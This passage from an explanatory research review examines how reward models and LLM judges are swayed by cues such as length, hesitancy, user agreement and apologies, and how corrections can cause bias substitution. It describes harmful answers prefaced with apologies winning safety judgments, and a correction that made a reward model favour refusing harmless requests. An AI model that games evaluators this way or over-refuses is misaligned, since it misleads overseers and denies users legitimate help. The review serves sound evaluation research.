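| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, and it mostly picked the longer answer. The four newer models favored shorter answers, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Some of the penalty on wordy answers may be deserved, because the small model that expanded them could have added mistakes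 or confusing detail.

Projection nearly closed the gap for DeBERTa and reduced it by about three quarters for three of the newer models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap only fell from 7.5 to 5.5 points. Removing the bias didn't make DeBERTa any better at maths, so it then performed at about chance.

The correlation between length and reward would not have shown the overcorrection. On RewardBench 2, all four newer models still gave longer answers higher rewards, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, perhaps because the longer answers were often better. The projection raised these correlations slightly, as it should if it removes a penalty on length, so anyone judging it by whether they moved towards zero would have called it a failure.

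### Answers that express doubt

The same method worked on a bias against hesitant answers. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After projection, the effect of the hesitant wording ranged from a 1.8-point loss to a 3.6-point gain, depending on the model.

The corrected models also distinguished better between justified and unjustified doubt. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer at least 98% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. After projection, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time when it could identify the answer and 34% when it couldn't. However, this means it favoured needless hesitation in about a third of the cases where it knew the answer.

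Projection worked less consistently on biases related to an answer's position in a list. On multiple-choice maths, it reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

Projecting out length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The AllenAI model lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues call the corrected models "non-inferior", but their test rules out only a loss of 5 points or more, as large as the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard.

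### When the direction also carries useful information

Projection removes everything along a direction, including any useful information. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the cue's direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), so that it lies partly along the correctness axis. Two answers that differ by 1 in correctness and not at all in length used to differ by 1 in reward. After projection, the difference is

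$$1 - 0.6 \times (0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.4$$

The correction has removed 60% of the reward for being right. A smaller α would preserve more of that reward but also more of the bias.

This happened when Fein and colleagues tested stated confidence. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it got right. Full projection raised the correlation between that preference and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, presumably because the Llama model's preference for confidence already tracked its accuracy. Half-strength projection left the Llama model's correlation unchanged, so the best strength has to be found separately for each model.

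Agreement with the user was even harder to correct. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions the reward models could answer, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Projecting out agreement lowered this rate for some models but also made them reject more correct suggestions. On a set of BigBench questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on questions it couldn't answer itself, it followed correct suggestions only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

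A further test may explain this. A linear classifier trained on the activations could not reliably distinguish agreement with a right claim from agreement with a wrong one. Its AUC was 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the two kinds of agreement lie in the same direction, no projection can remove only the harmful kind.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) found a similar problem with judges that prefer their own answers. Shifting the judge's activations reversed up to 97% of its biased votes, but it also reversed many votes where the judge's own answer was better.

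Fein and colleagues also count sensitivity to particular models' writing styles among the biases that a simple projection can't fix. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more predictable an answer was to that model than to the other nine. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Averaged over the ten language models, the size of the correlation was only about 0.1. Some of the correlation may reflect quality, since answers that resemble a good model's writing may also be better.

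The evidence that style is hard to remove by projection is weaker than the evidence for agreement. A linear classifier detected style only moderately well (AUC 0.66 to 0.85), which suggests that no single direction captures it. But removing one direction lowered the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length.

### Choosing among answers to the same question

A correction to a reward model matters most when the model is used to choose between answers. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each question, then selected the answer each reward model scored highest, without a correction and with each of the two methods. They fitted both corrections on separate questions. For AlpacaEval, they found a new length direction by comparing the longest and shortest answers to each question.

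The length curve did very well by the usual measure, the correlation between reward and length pooled over all AlpacaEval answers. It reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But pooling mixes answers to different questions. For best-of-N selection, the correlation within each question is the relevant one, because selection only compares answers to the same question.

The relationship between length and reward can differ a lot between answers to the same prompt and answers pooled across prompts. Suppose a factual question gets answers of 100 and 200 words, both with a reward of 1, and a request for an essay gets answers of 500 and 600 words, both with a reward of 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four answers, reward rises by about 0.47 per 100 words. Subtracting that trend brings the pooled correlation to zero but introduces a bias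 against length, because the longer answer to each prompt now scores about 0.47 less than the shorter one.

The table shows the average within-question correlation on AlpacaEval and the share of correct answers chosen on GSM8K.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve | Correlation, projection | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, curve | Accuracy, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
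| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

With the curve, all four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before. Two of those three had originally favoured longer answers, and the third, from AllenAI, had already favoured shorter ones.

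On GSM8K, the error was in the opposite direction. The newer models had almost no length bias within a question, but after the correction they favoured longer answers, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.15. The fitted curve must have sloped downwards, probably because harder problems get longer answers that are more often wrong. Subtracting it therefore gave longer answers an unwarranted increase in score.

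Projection brought the correlation closer to zero for every model on AlpacaEval and also improved the answers chosen by four of the five. Those answers had length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the uncorrected choices. Projection made the AllenAI model's choices worse (46.2%), and the curve did less harm (48.7%). On GSM8K, projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all the gain came from DeBERTa.

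*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) presents the same experiment as an example of a correction that passes its test and then fails in use. It also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such a failure. The two papers share authors who developed the projection method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The retest doesn't contradict the training gains that Huang and colleagues found. They also compared answers to the same question, but with older reward models, which probably had a stronger preference for length. When a reward model has little preference for length among answers to the same question, the curve mostly subtracts differences between questions. Subtracting each question's average reward and average length before fitting the curve would avoid this error, but the correction would still depend on the assumption that longer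 answers are no better.

### Steering a judge

The same idea applies to judges that write their scores as text. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven judges scored answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues such as a note that only 19% of reviewers had rated the answer highly. On Llama-3.1-8B, negative notes like this lowered the average score by 1.56 points. Positive notes also lowered it, by 0.46. People who compared the answers with and without the negative notes rated them as equally good.

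The researchers then looked for each cue's direction in the activations of three open-weight judges. They steered the judges by adding or subtracting a fixed amount of that direction partway through the model's calculation, rather than projecting it out. When Llama scored answers without any note, adding the direction for negative reviews shifted its scores by 3.43 points, while random directions of the same size shifted them by an average of 0.31. Directions for other cues shifted them by 1.38, so the cues seem to share part of their representation.

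Subtracting the direction brought the scores of biased answers closer to their original values. The table shows how much of the shift in the score distribution the subtraction removed. For the middle column, Xu and colleagues estimated the direction from answers other than the ones they tested.

| Negative cue | Steering | Steering, new answers | Rewriting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 62% | 54% | 11% |
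| Poor reviews | 61% | 51% | 9% |
| Claim that nobody revised the answer | 52% | 45% | 15% |

About half of the bias therefore remained on new answers. A language model told to neutralise the cue did the rewriting. This makes rewriting a weak comparison for the last two cues, because deleting the note would restore the original answer exactly. Steering also didn't fully restore the order of the scores. For poor reviews, the correlation between the steered and original scores was only 0.67.

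Xu and colleagues describe steering as a test of what causes the bias, not as a way to remove it. They tested the subtraction only on answers that had lost at least two points because of the cue. Projection removes only what is present along a direction, but steering subtracts the same amount from every answer, so it would probably inflate the scores of answers without the cue. To avoid this, an evaluator would first have to detect which answers needed correcting. A simple detector based on the same directions reached an AUC of 0.82 on unfamiliar benchmarks when predicting which answers the judge would mark down, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Steering also used only one direction at a time, although each bias occupied three to five.

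## Do the corrections hold when judges rate harm and ethics?

Judges also decide which answers are safe, but researchers have tested most of the corrections so far on facts, mathematics or general chat. Harm is harder to judge because there is often no answer key, and cues such as an apology are harder to separate from the content. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" can be a complete and correct response to a dangerous request, but a response that opens with the same apology and then gives the dangerous instructions is still harmful. Refusals also tend to be short, so a correction that reduces a judge's preference for long answers may increase its preference for refusals.

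*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of over 7 million answers, lists "safety-prefaced compliance" and partial help among the cases that simple rules can't classify. It used two judges from different model families to reduce the chance that they shared one notion of safety. On borderline answers, the judges agreed much more often when the only options were safe and unsafe. This agreement is reassuring only if the judges aren't responding to the same cue.

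### An apology in front of a harmful answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of answers. The 576 prompts concerned child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm, and trained annotators had marked the safer answer in each pair. The researchers then added cues that shouldn't affect safety, such as an apology, a fake source or wordier phrasing. In one example, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" comes before ten tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory.

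In the first test, the judge compared an answer with its altered copy and should have called a tie. In the second, the researchers added the cue to every answer from one of two models and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They averaged the results of both tests over the two answer orders, so the apology effects below are what remained after order swapping. Effects are in percentage points, and a positive number means the judge preferred the apology or the first position.

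| Judge | Apology, same answer | Apology, two models | Order, two models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 | 70% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

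GPT-4 Turbo rated the apologetic copy safer almost every time. The effect is smaller when judges compare answers from two models, because those answers also differ in substance, but a 15-point shift is still enough to reorder a safety ranking. Random variation can't explain the shift, since rerunning the judges never moved a win rate by more than about a point.

A judge's agreement with human annotators did not reveal how much apologies swayed it. Apologies hardly affected Command R Plus's judgments, but it agreed with the annotators less than almost any other judge did. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can match the labels just by looking for apologies.

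Wordier phrasing moved win rates by at most 2 points. This may be partly because the prompt included a worked example in which an answer and its longer paraphrase were a tie. The prompt had no such example for apologies, and adding one would be an easy correction to try.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did test one remedy, a majority vote among several judges, which they call a jury. The best of their three juries combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen for their robustness, agreement with people and opposing order biases. This jury was much less sensitive to the cues than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Its agreement with people was 70%, no better than that of its best members.

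The table suggests that such a jury would still have a large apology bias, though one far below GPT-4 Turbo's 97 points. When the two answers are nearly identical, Command R Plus almost always calls a tie, so the apology wins only if both other judges choose it. If Sonnet chooses it in 46% of cases and Llama in 66%, both do so in about 30% of cases when their errors are independent, and in up to 46% when they coincide. Only one of the 11 judges, Command R, clearly marked apologies down, so a jury has few judges that could offset this bias.

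### Retraining on answers that fool the reward model

REFORM, a method from Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, looks for a reward model's errors without anyone having to name the cue. It starts with a language model trained to write the kind of answer people prefer. At each step, REFORM takes that model's five most likely next tokens and keeps the one with the lowest reward:

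$$y_i = \underset{v\,\in\,\text{top 5}}{\arg\min}\; r(x, [y_{<i}, v])$$

Here x is the request and y with the subscript <i is the text so far. An extra term keeps the text readable. All five candidates are plausible continuations of a good answer, so the resulting answer should still be good, but the reward model underrates it. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers that the reward model overrates.

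Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They labelled the variants that reversed the ranking correctly, added them to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. When they instead trained the existing model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, about chance.

Researchers tested REFORM on two datasets about harmlessness. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three pairs and nine pairs, and could be due to chance. When the researchers padded the preferred answers, misspelt words or repeated phrases, the retrained models generally lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. They also did better than models trained with RRM, which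 needs about seven times as much training data. Retraining with REFORM made the models slightly less resistant to odd capitalisation.

These tests altered only the better answer, so they show whether a harmless answer still wins when it is badly presented. They did not test whether a harmful answer can win by sounding safe, as happened with the apologies.

The evidence on spurious associations is weaker. The retrained reward model gave fewer extremely low scores to rejected answers. The researchers read those answers and found that many contained features that shouldn't have affected their scores, but they don't report how many. Language models trained on the new rewards also produced slightly less harmful answers according to Gemini, which may have biases of its own.

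One of REFORM's examples shows how messy harmlessness data can be. A user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, and both answers in the dataset describe methods. The reward model gave 3.28 to the answer people preferred and 2.08 to the other. REFORM's variant, a refusal with scrambled capitals ("CybeaR AttaCK"), scored −1.21. The low score may have been due to the capitals or to the refusal itself. Retraining teaches the model to score the refusal above the rejected answer, but the human label still marks a description of an attack as a good answer.

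### Why refusals are easy to recognise

A safety benchmark needs both requests that a model should refuse and requests that only sound dangerous. Otherwise, a reward model could get full marks by always favouring refusal or always favouring compliance. *RewardBench* (2024) found reward models of both kinds.

RM-Bench includes requests that a model should answer and requests it should refuse, and it varies the style of the answers. Style matters a good deal when the right response is to help. In Liu and colleagues' results on these requests, InternLM2-20B preferred the helpful answer to the refusal 94.7% of the time when the helpful answer had the richer style, but only 53.5% when the refusal did. Style affected Skywork-Reward less, with rates of 96.4% and 89.6%.

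Style hardly matters when the right response is to refuse. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on ordinary preference data. It chose the refusal 99.1% of the time when the refusal had the richer style and 96.9% when it didn't. Refusals have familiar wording, so a reward model can get these items right without assessing the harm. The refusals in these pairs are also real, so a high score doesn't show that the model would reject a response that apologizes and then complies.

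The style-controlled analysis in *WorldPM* fits this pattern. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 preference data, adding length and formatting to the prediction raised accuracy on RM-Bench's chat items from 51.9% to 78.3%. Accuracy rose only from 98.6% to 99.7% on requests an assistant should refuse, and from 87.9% to 90.5% on requests it should answer. The largest change on refusals was from 88.7% to 96.8%, for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on other data.

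Such a gain doesn't mean that the reward model has become fairer. The method lets each model use style in whatever way helps it most, and if refusals are usually the shorter answers, length alone points to the right choice. The analysis also adjusts only for length and markdown, not for apologies or warnings. As training on forum votes continued, *WorldPM*'s models got worse at handling requests that only sound harmful, which the researchers attribute to growing caution.

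### A length correction that favoured refusals

*Patterning in Practice* has the clearest example of a correction that works in general and fails on safety. The method estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the reward model's errors on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. It then gives pair j the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha s_j$$

where s is positive if the pair pushes the model towards the desired change and α sets the strength. The desired change was more errors on easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, and fewer on hard pairs, where it favours the wrong one. If a weight came out negative, the researchers swapped the pair's labels.

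Retraining a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with these weights raised hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%, while average accuracy barely changed (66.9% to 66.4%). The table shows the results on the safety items. The gap is easy minus hard accuracy, so a gap of zero would mean no style bias.

| Training | Should answer, easy | Should answer, hard | Gap | Should refuse, easy | Should refuse, hard | Gap |
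|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 74.9% | 21.4 | 99.1% | 96.9% | 2.2 |
| Reweighted | 52.2% | 89.1% | −36.9 | 92.8% | 99.8% | −7.0 |
| Reweighted, a target for each domain | 94.6% | 84.7% | 9.9 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 0.6 |

The first correction reversed the bias. On harmless requests, the reward model now scored a plain refusal above a fuller, helpful answer almost half the time. Even when the refusal and the answer had the same style, its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%, so the correction had made it favour refusals more in general.

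Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. 27% of them, nearly 600 pairs, had negative weights, so the correction trained the model to prefer the refusal in those cases. Length explained about 60% of the reduction in weight, and the rest was specific to refusals.

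Setting those weights back to 1 shrank the loss on easy pairs where the model should answer the request from 44.1 points to 13.3, and kept the overall gain on hard pairs. Setting separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and the two kinds of safety item worked better on safety. It removed about half of the original gap on requests the model should answer, but the overall gain on hard pairs was smaller (10.2 points instead of 14.2), and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. The targets and the test both came from RM-Bench, so these results may overstate how well the method works.

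Editing a finished reward model can do less damage if the edit is narrow. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. It finds the ten features that respond most reliably to markdown and sets them to zero. Across six reward models, hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on average, while safety accuracy fell by only 0.8.

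Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text, without separating the features first, worked very badly. One Skywork model's safety accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 50.1%. Across all domains, its accuracy fell to 20.8% on easy pairs and rose to 81.5% on hard pairs, so it now strongly preferred plain text.

Sun and colleagues' safety figure combines both kinds of request and all styles, so a small average change could hide larger ones that cancel out. They also tested polite phrases, a cue that resembles an apology. Adding these phrases to the worse answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing the matching features raised it to 66.0%. Repeating the test with apologies added to harmful answers would show whether the method can fix the bias that juries don't remove.

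### What remains untested on harm

Rubrics are an obvious way to try to stop apologies from misleading judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest letting the judge reason first and asking it specific questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites their apology result as a reason to score conversations about mental health crises with explicit clinical criteria. Both are arguments for rubrics and don't measure how much bias rubrics remove. In the HealthBench tests described earlier, judges still showed some self-preference when they used a detailed rubric, including on items about emergency referrals.

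Among the training methods, Crome raised safety accuracy on RewardBench, while Lu and colleagues' relevance signal slightly lowered it. Neither result measures how much a cue such as an apology still sways the reward model.

The evidence for warnings and self-critique comes from tasks other than rating harm and ethics. Soumik used general chat and pairs with equal content, and none of the seven cues that Yin and colleagues tested is an apology. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told judges rating answers to factual and financial questions to ignore citation formatting and source labels. This instruction could reduce the bias but also make the judges worse at telling better answers from poorer ones. A judge told to ignore apologies might likewise overlook a genuine refusal.

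Reference answers have helped mostly with factual questions and general chat. A refusal could serve as the reference for a plainly dangerous request. But there are many good ways to reply to a person in distress, and a single reference would penalise some of them, as it did with summaries.

Calibration works with any labels people can supply, but when a correction is reused for a new model, apologies could distort it, as wordiness did in the earlier example. If the new model opens its unsafe answers with an apology, the judge may miss far more of them than it did in the calibration set.

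These tests all concern harmful requests or health, where trained annotators can often agree on the safer answer. For instance, two annotators agreed on 97% of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's pairs about child sexual abuse. When thoughtful people disagree about a moral dilemma, there is no agreed answer to compare the judge's verdict with. An experimenter can still check whether an apology or a longer answer changes the verdict, but bringing the judge closer to human labels also brings it closer to the views of the people who supplied them.

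## Does removing one cue push models towards another?

The length correction described in the previous section made a reward model favour refusals, so the reward model itself moved from one bias to another. A model trained on corrected scores can also acquire a new bias even if the reward model hasn't, because many features of its answers occur together and rewarding one makes the others more common. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, where a correction reduces the effect of one cue but the trained model moves towards another and its answers don't get better.

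An evaluator can detect a shift in a judge by measuring its response to several cues on the same answers before and after the correction. A shift in the trained model shows up only in the new answers it writes.

### When the judge moves to another cue

When Soumik's judges reasoned step by step, they became less biased towards markdown but more likely to pick padded answers. That experiment wasn't designed to explain why the two changes went together, but there is a better-controlled one from image recognition. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) made pictures of cars, each with a background and another object beside the car. A classifier had to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and the object matched it in 95% (such as a stop sign for urban cars or a cow for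 country cars).

The classifier could therefore do well without using the car itself. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 97.6% on pictures with this mix, but it fell by 69 points when neither the background nor the object matched the car. The researchers then tried four methods that use labels marking a cue in the training pictures to correct for it, generally by reweighting or resampling the pictures. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier lost when one cue didn't match the car.

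| Training | Loss from object, background corrected | Loss from background, object corrected | Loss from background, both corrected | Loss from object, both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no correction) | 11.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| gDRO | 26.9 | 31.4 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| DI | 27.0 | 36.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 60.2 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| DFR | 13.6 | 19.1 | 10.7 | 6.9 |

Correcting for one cue increased the loss from the other in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. When a correction made the background uninformative, the object still indicated the correct answer 95% of the time, and it was presumably easier to learn than the shape of the car. Correcting for both cues reduced both losses with every method.

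A reward model retrained on pairs balanced for length could come to rely more on bold text for the same reason. But training against one cue can also weaken another. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, training against false claims of majority opinion also halved the effect of answer order, which wasn't in the training data. Li and colleagues developed a method that trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture. It cut both losses to under 3 points, but someone still has to know which cues to alter.

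In theory, subtracting a cue from a trained reward model does not push it towards other cues. Lamparth and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of cues plus a remainder. Subtracting one cue's term sets its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged on the answers used to estimate them. An evaluator who checks those answers will see no side effects, but a model trained on the corrected reward can still change in other ways.

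### How a trained model can move when the judge doesn't

Reinforcement learning for language models usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and π is the trained model's probability of giving answer y to question x. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its total reward, so all its features become more or less common too.

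Suppose that length and confidence each have a variance of 1 among the starting model's answers and a correlation of −0.5, because doubts and caveats take words. The reward gives each a weight of 0.5. If the features follow a normal distribution, training shifts their averages by the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by β:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

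Length and confidence both rise by 0.25/β. Setting the weight on length to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} -0.25 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the reward for length doubles the drift in confidence, although confidence has the same weight in the reward as before. Longer answers tend to be less confident, so the reward for length had been limiting the drift. Confident answers also tend to be short, so the answers become shorter than the starting model's even though the reward no longer depends on length. Larger rewards don't explain the larger drift, because the reward's variance among the starting model's answers is 0.25 both before and after the correction.

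In this calculation, correcting for one cue doesn't shift a fixed amount of pressure onto the others. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations between length and confidence, with all shifts in units of 1/β.

| Correlation | Length, before | Confidence, before | Length, after | Confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
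| +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If longer answers tend to be more confident, removing the reward for length reduces the drift in confidence by a third. If length and confidence are uncorrelated, it makes no difference. In general, removing a reward weight of a on length changes the drift in confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. The same correction can therefore push one model towards confidence and another away from it, depending on the sign of ρ.

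The same rule applies to quality. If answer length and completeness have a correlation of 0.4, removing a weight of 0.5 from length lowers average completeness by 0.4 × 0.5 / β = 0.2/β. This happens even if the extra words themselves add nothing, because the reward for length had been making complete answers more likely.

When a leaderboard corrects for one cue, developers who tune their models to it can shift to another, much as a training algorithm does. Arena added controls for emoji and tone some months after those for length and markdown, though there is no evidence that the earlier controls had pushed models towards emoji or a livelier tone.

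### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for length from its score:

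$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. With λ at 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points. The researchers ran 600 training steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, and repeated each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
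| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. So the penalised model got more answers wrong but gave higher confidence ratings, and those ratings were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU didn't change, which suggests that it still had the factual knowledge.

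In the control runs, which had no penalty, confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed at the starting model's level, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

It is less clear why the penalty had this effect. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging and that reward models favour confident answers, as in the worked example. But brevity may also have lowered accuracy directly, by leaving the model less room to work towards an answer, in which case the reward for confidence might have little to do with the loss. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help separate these explanations.

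This reward model also may not have had much length bias to remove. In the maths test by Fein and colleagues, it already marked down correct answers for being wordy, although it mildly favoured longer answers to the same AlpacaEval question. The researchers chose the penalty's strength in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length, so the strongest setting may have penalised length far more than was needed to remove any bias. A milder or better-fitted correction might have reduced accuracy less.

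The evidence also comes from one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. A larger model may be able to shorten its answers without losing accuracy. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model both more confident and less accurate, but not how often this happens.

### Telling success from substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction by comparing two models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether average true quality changed, and whether there was a change in any cue that the correction didn't target and that shouldn't count.

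| Average quality | Other cues unchanged | Another cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length-penalty experiment is a case of harmful substitution when quality is measured by accuracy on TriviaQA. A contaminated success is easy to miss because the answers improve while the model also develops another problem, such as overconfidence. The next person to correct the reward then has to deal with that problem too.

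Some of the labels are stricter than their names suggest. A cue counts as changed whether it becomes stronger or weaker, so a correction that also reduced overconfidence would be labelled a contaminated success. A correction that made answers shorter without changing their quality would be labelled as having no effect, though many users would welcome it.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the cue carried useful information. To tell which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest training models with the correction applied at different strengths between 0% and 100%. If any partial correction improves quality over no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction was removing useful information.

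The outcome can also depend on the answers used to estimate the correction. In one simulation, the reward contained both a feature and its square, so the slope of the best-fitting line depended on the feature's values in the audit answers. The slope was 1.0 with one audit set, which made the method penalise the feature, and −1.4 with another, which made it reward the feature. The penalty led to harmful substitution and the extra reward to a contaminated success, because the feature happened to correlate with quality in the starting model's answers.

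### What a fixed audit set can't show

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench test a reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a collection can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds however many cues the benchmark covers, and even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

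The proof constructs four cases with the same audit set, reward and correction but different starting models, which lead to different results in training. The reward is length plus confidence plus quality, the correction removes length, and the three features are uncorrelated in the audit set. By the formula from the worked example, removing the length weight of 1 changes confidence and quality by −1/β times their respective correlations with length under the starting model.

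| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5/β | −0.25/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The audit set contains the same answers with the same rewards in all four cases, so every score calculated from it is also the same. The outcome depends on which features occur together in the starting model's own answers, which the audit set doesn't show. The table uses −0.5 for length and confidence to match the earlier example. The published proof uses +0.5, so in its version confidence falls in the middle two cases, which the taxonomy still counts as a change.

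The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also requires an audit set that differs from the starting model's own answers. If the audit answers come from the starting model, an evaluator who knows β can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what training will do. This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers the starting model rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

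A second theorem shows that the outcomes can be determined by measuring the average quality and the average level of each unwanted cue in answers from both trained models. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because these averages define the outcomes. The measurements are hard to get because they require a list of cues to check and a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's biases. If they show no shift towards another cue, that result applies only to the cues on the list.

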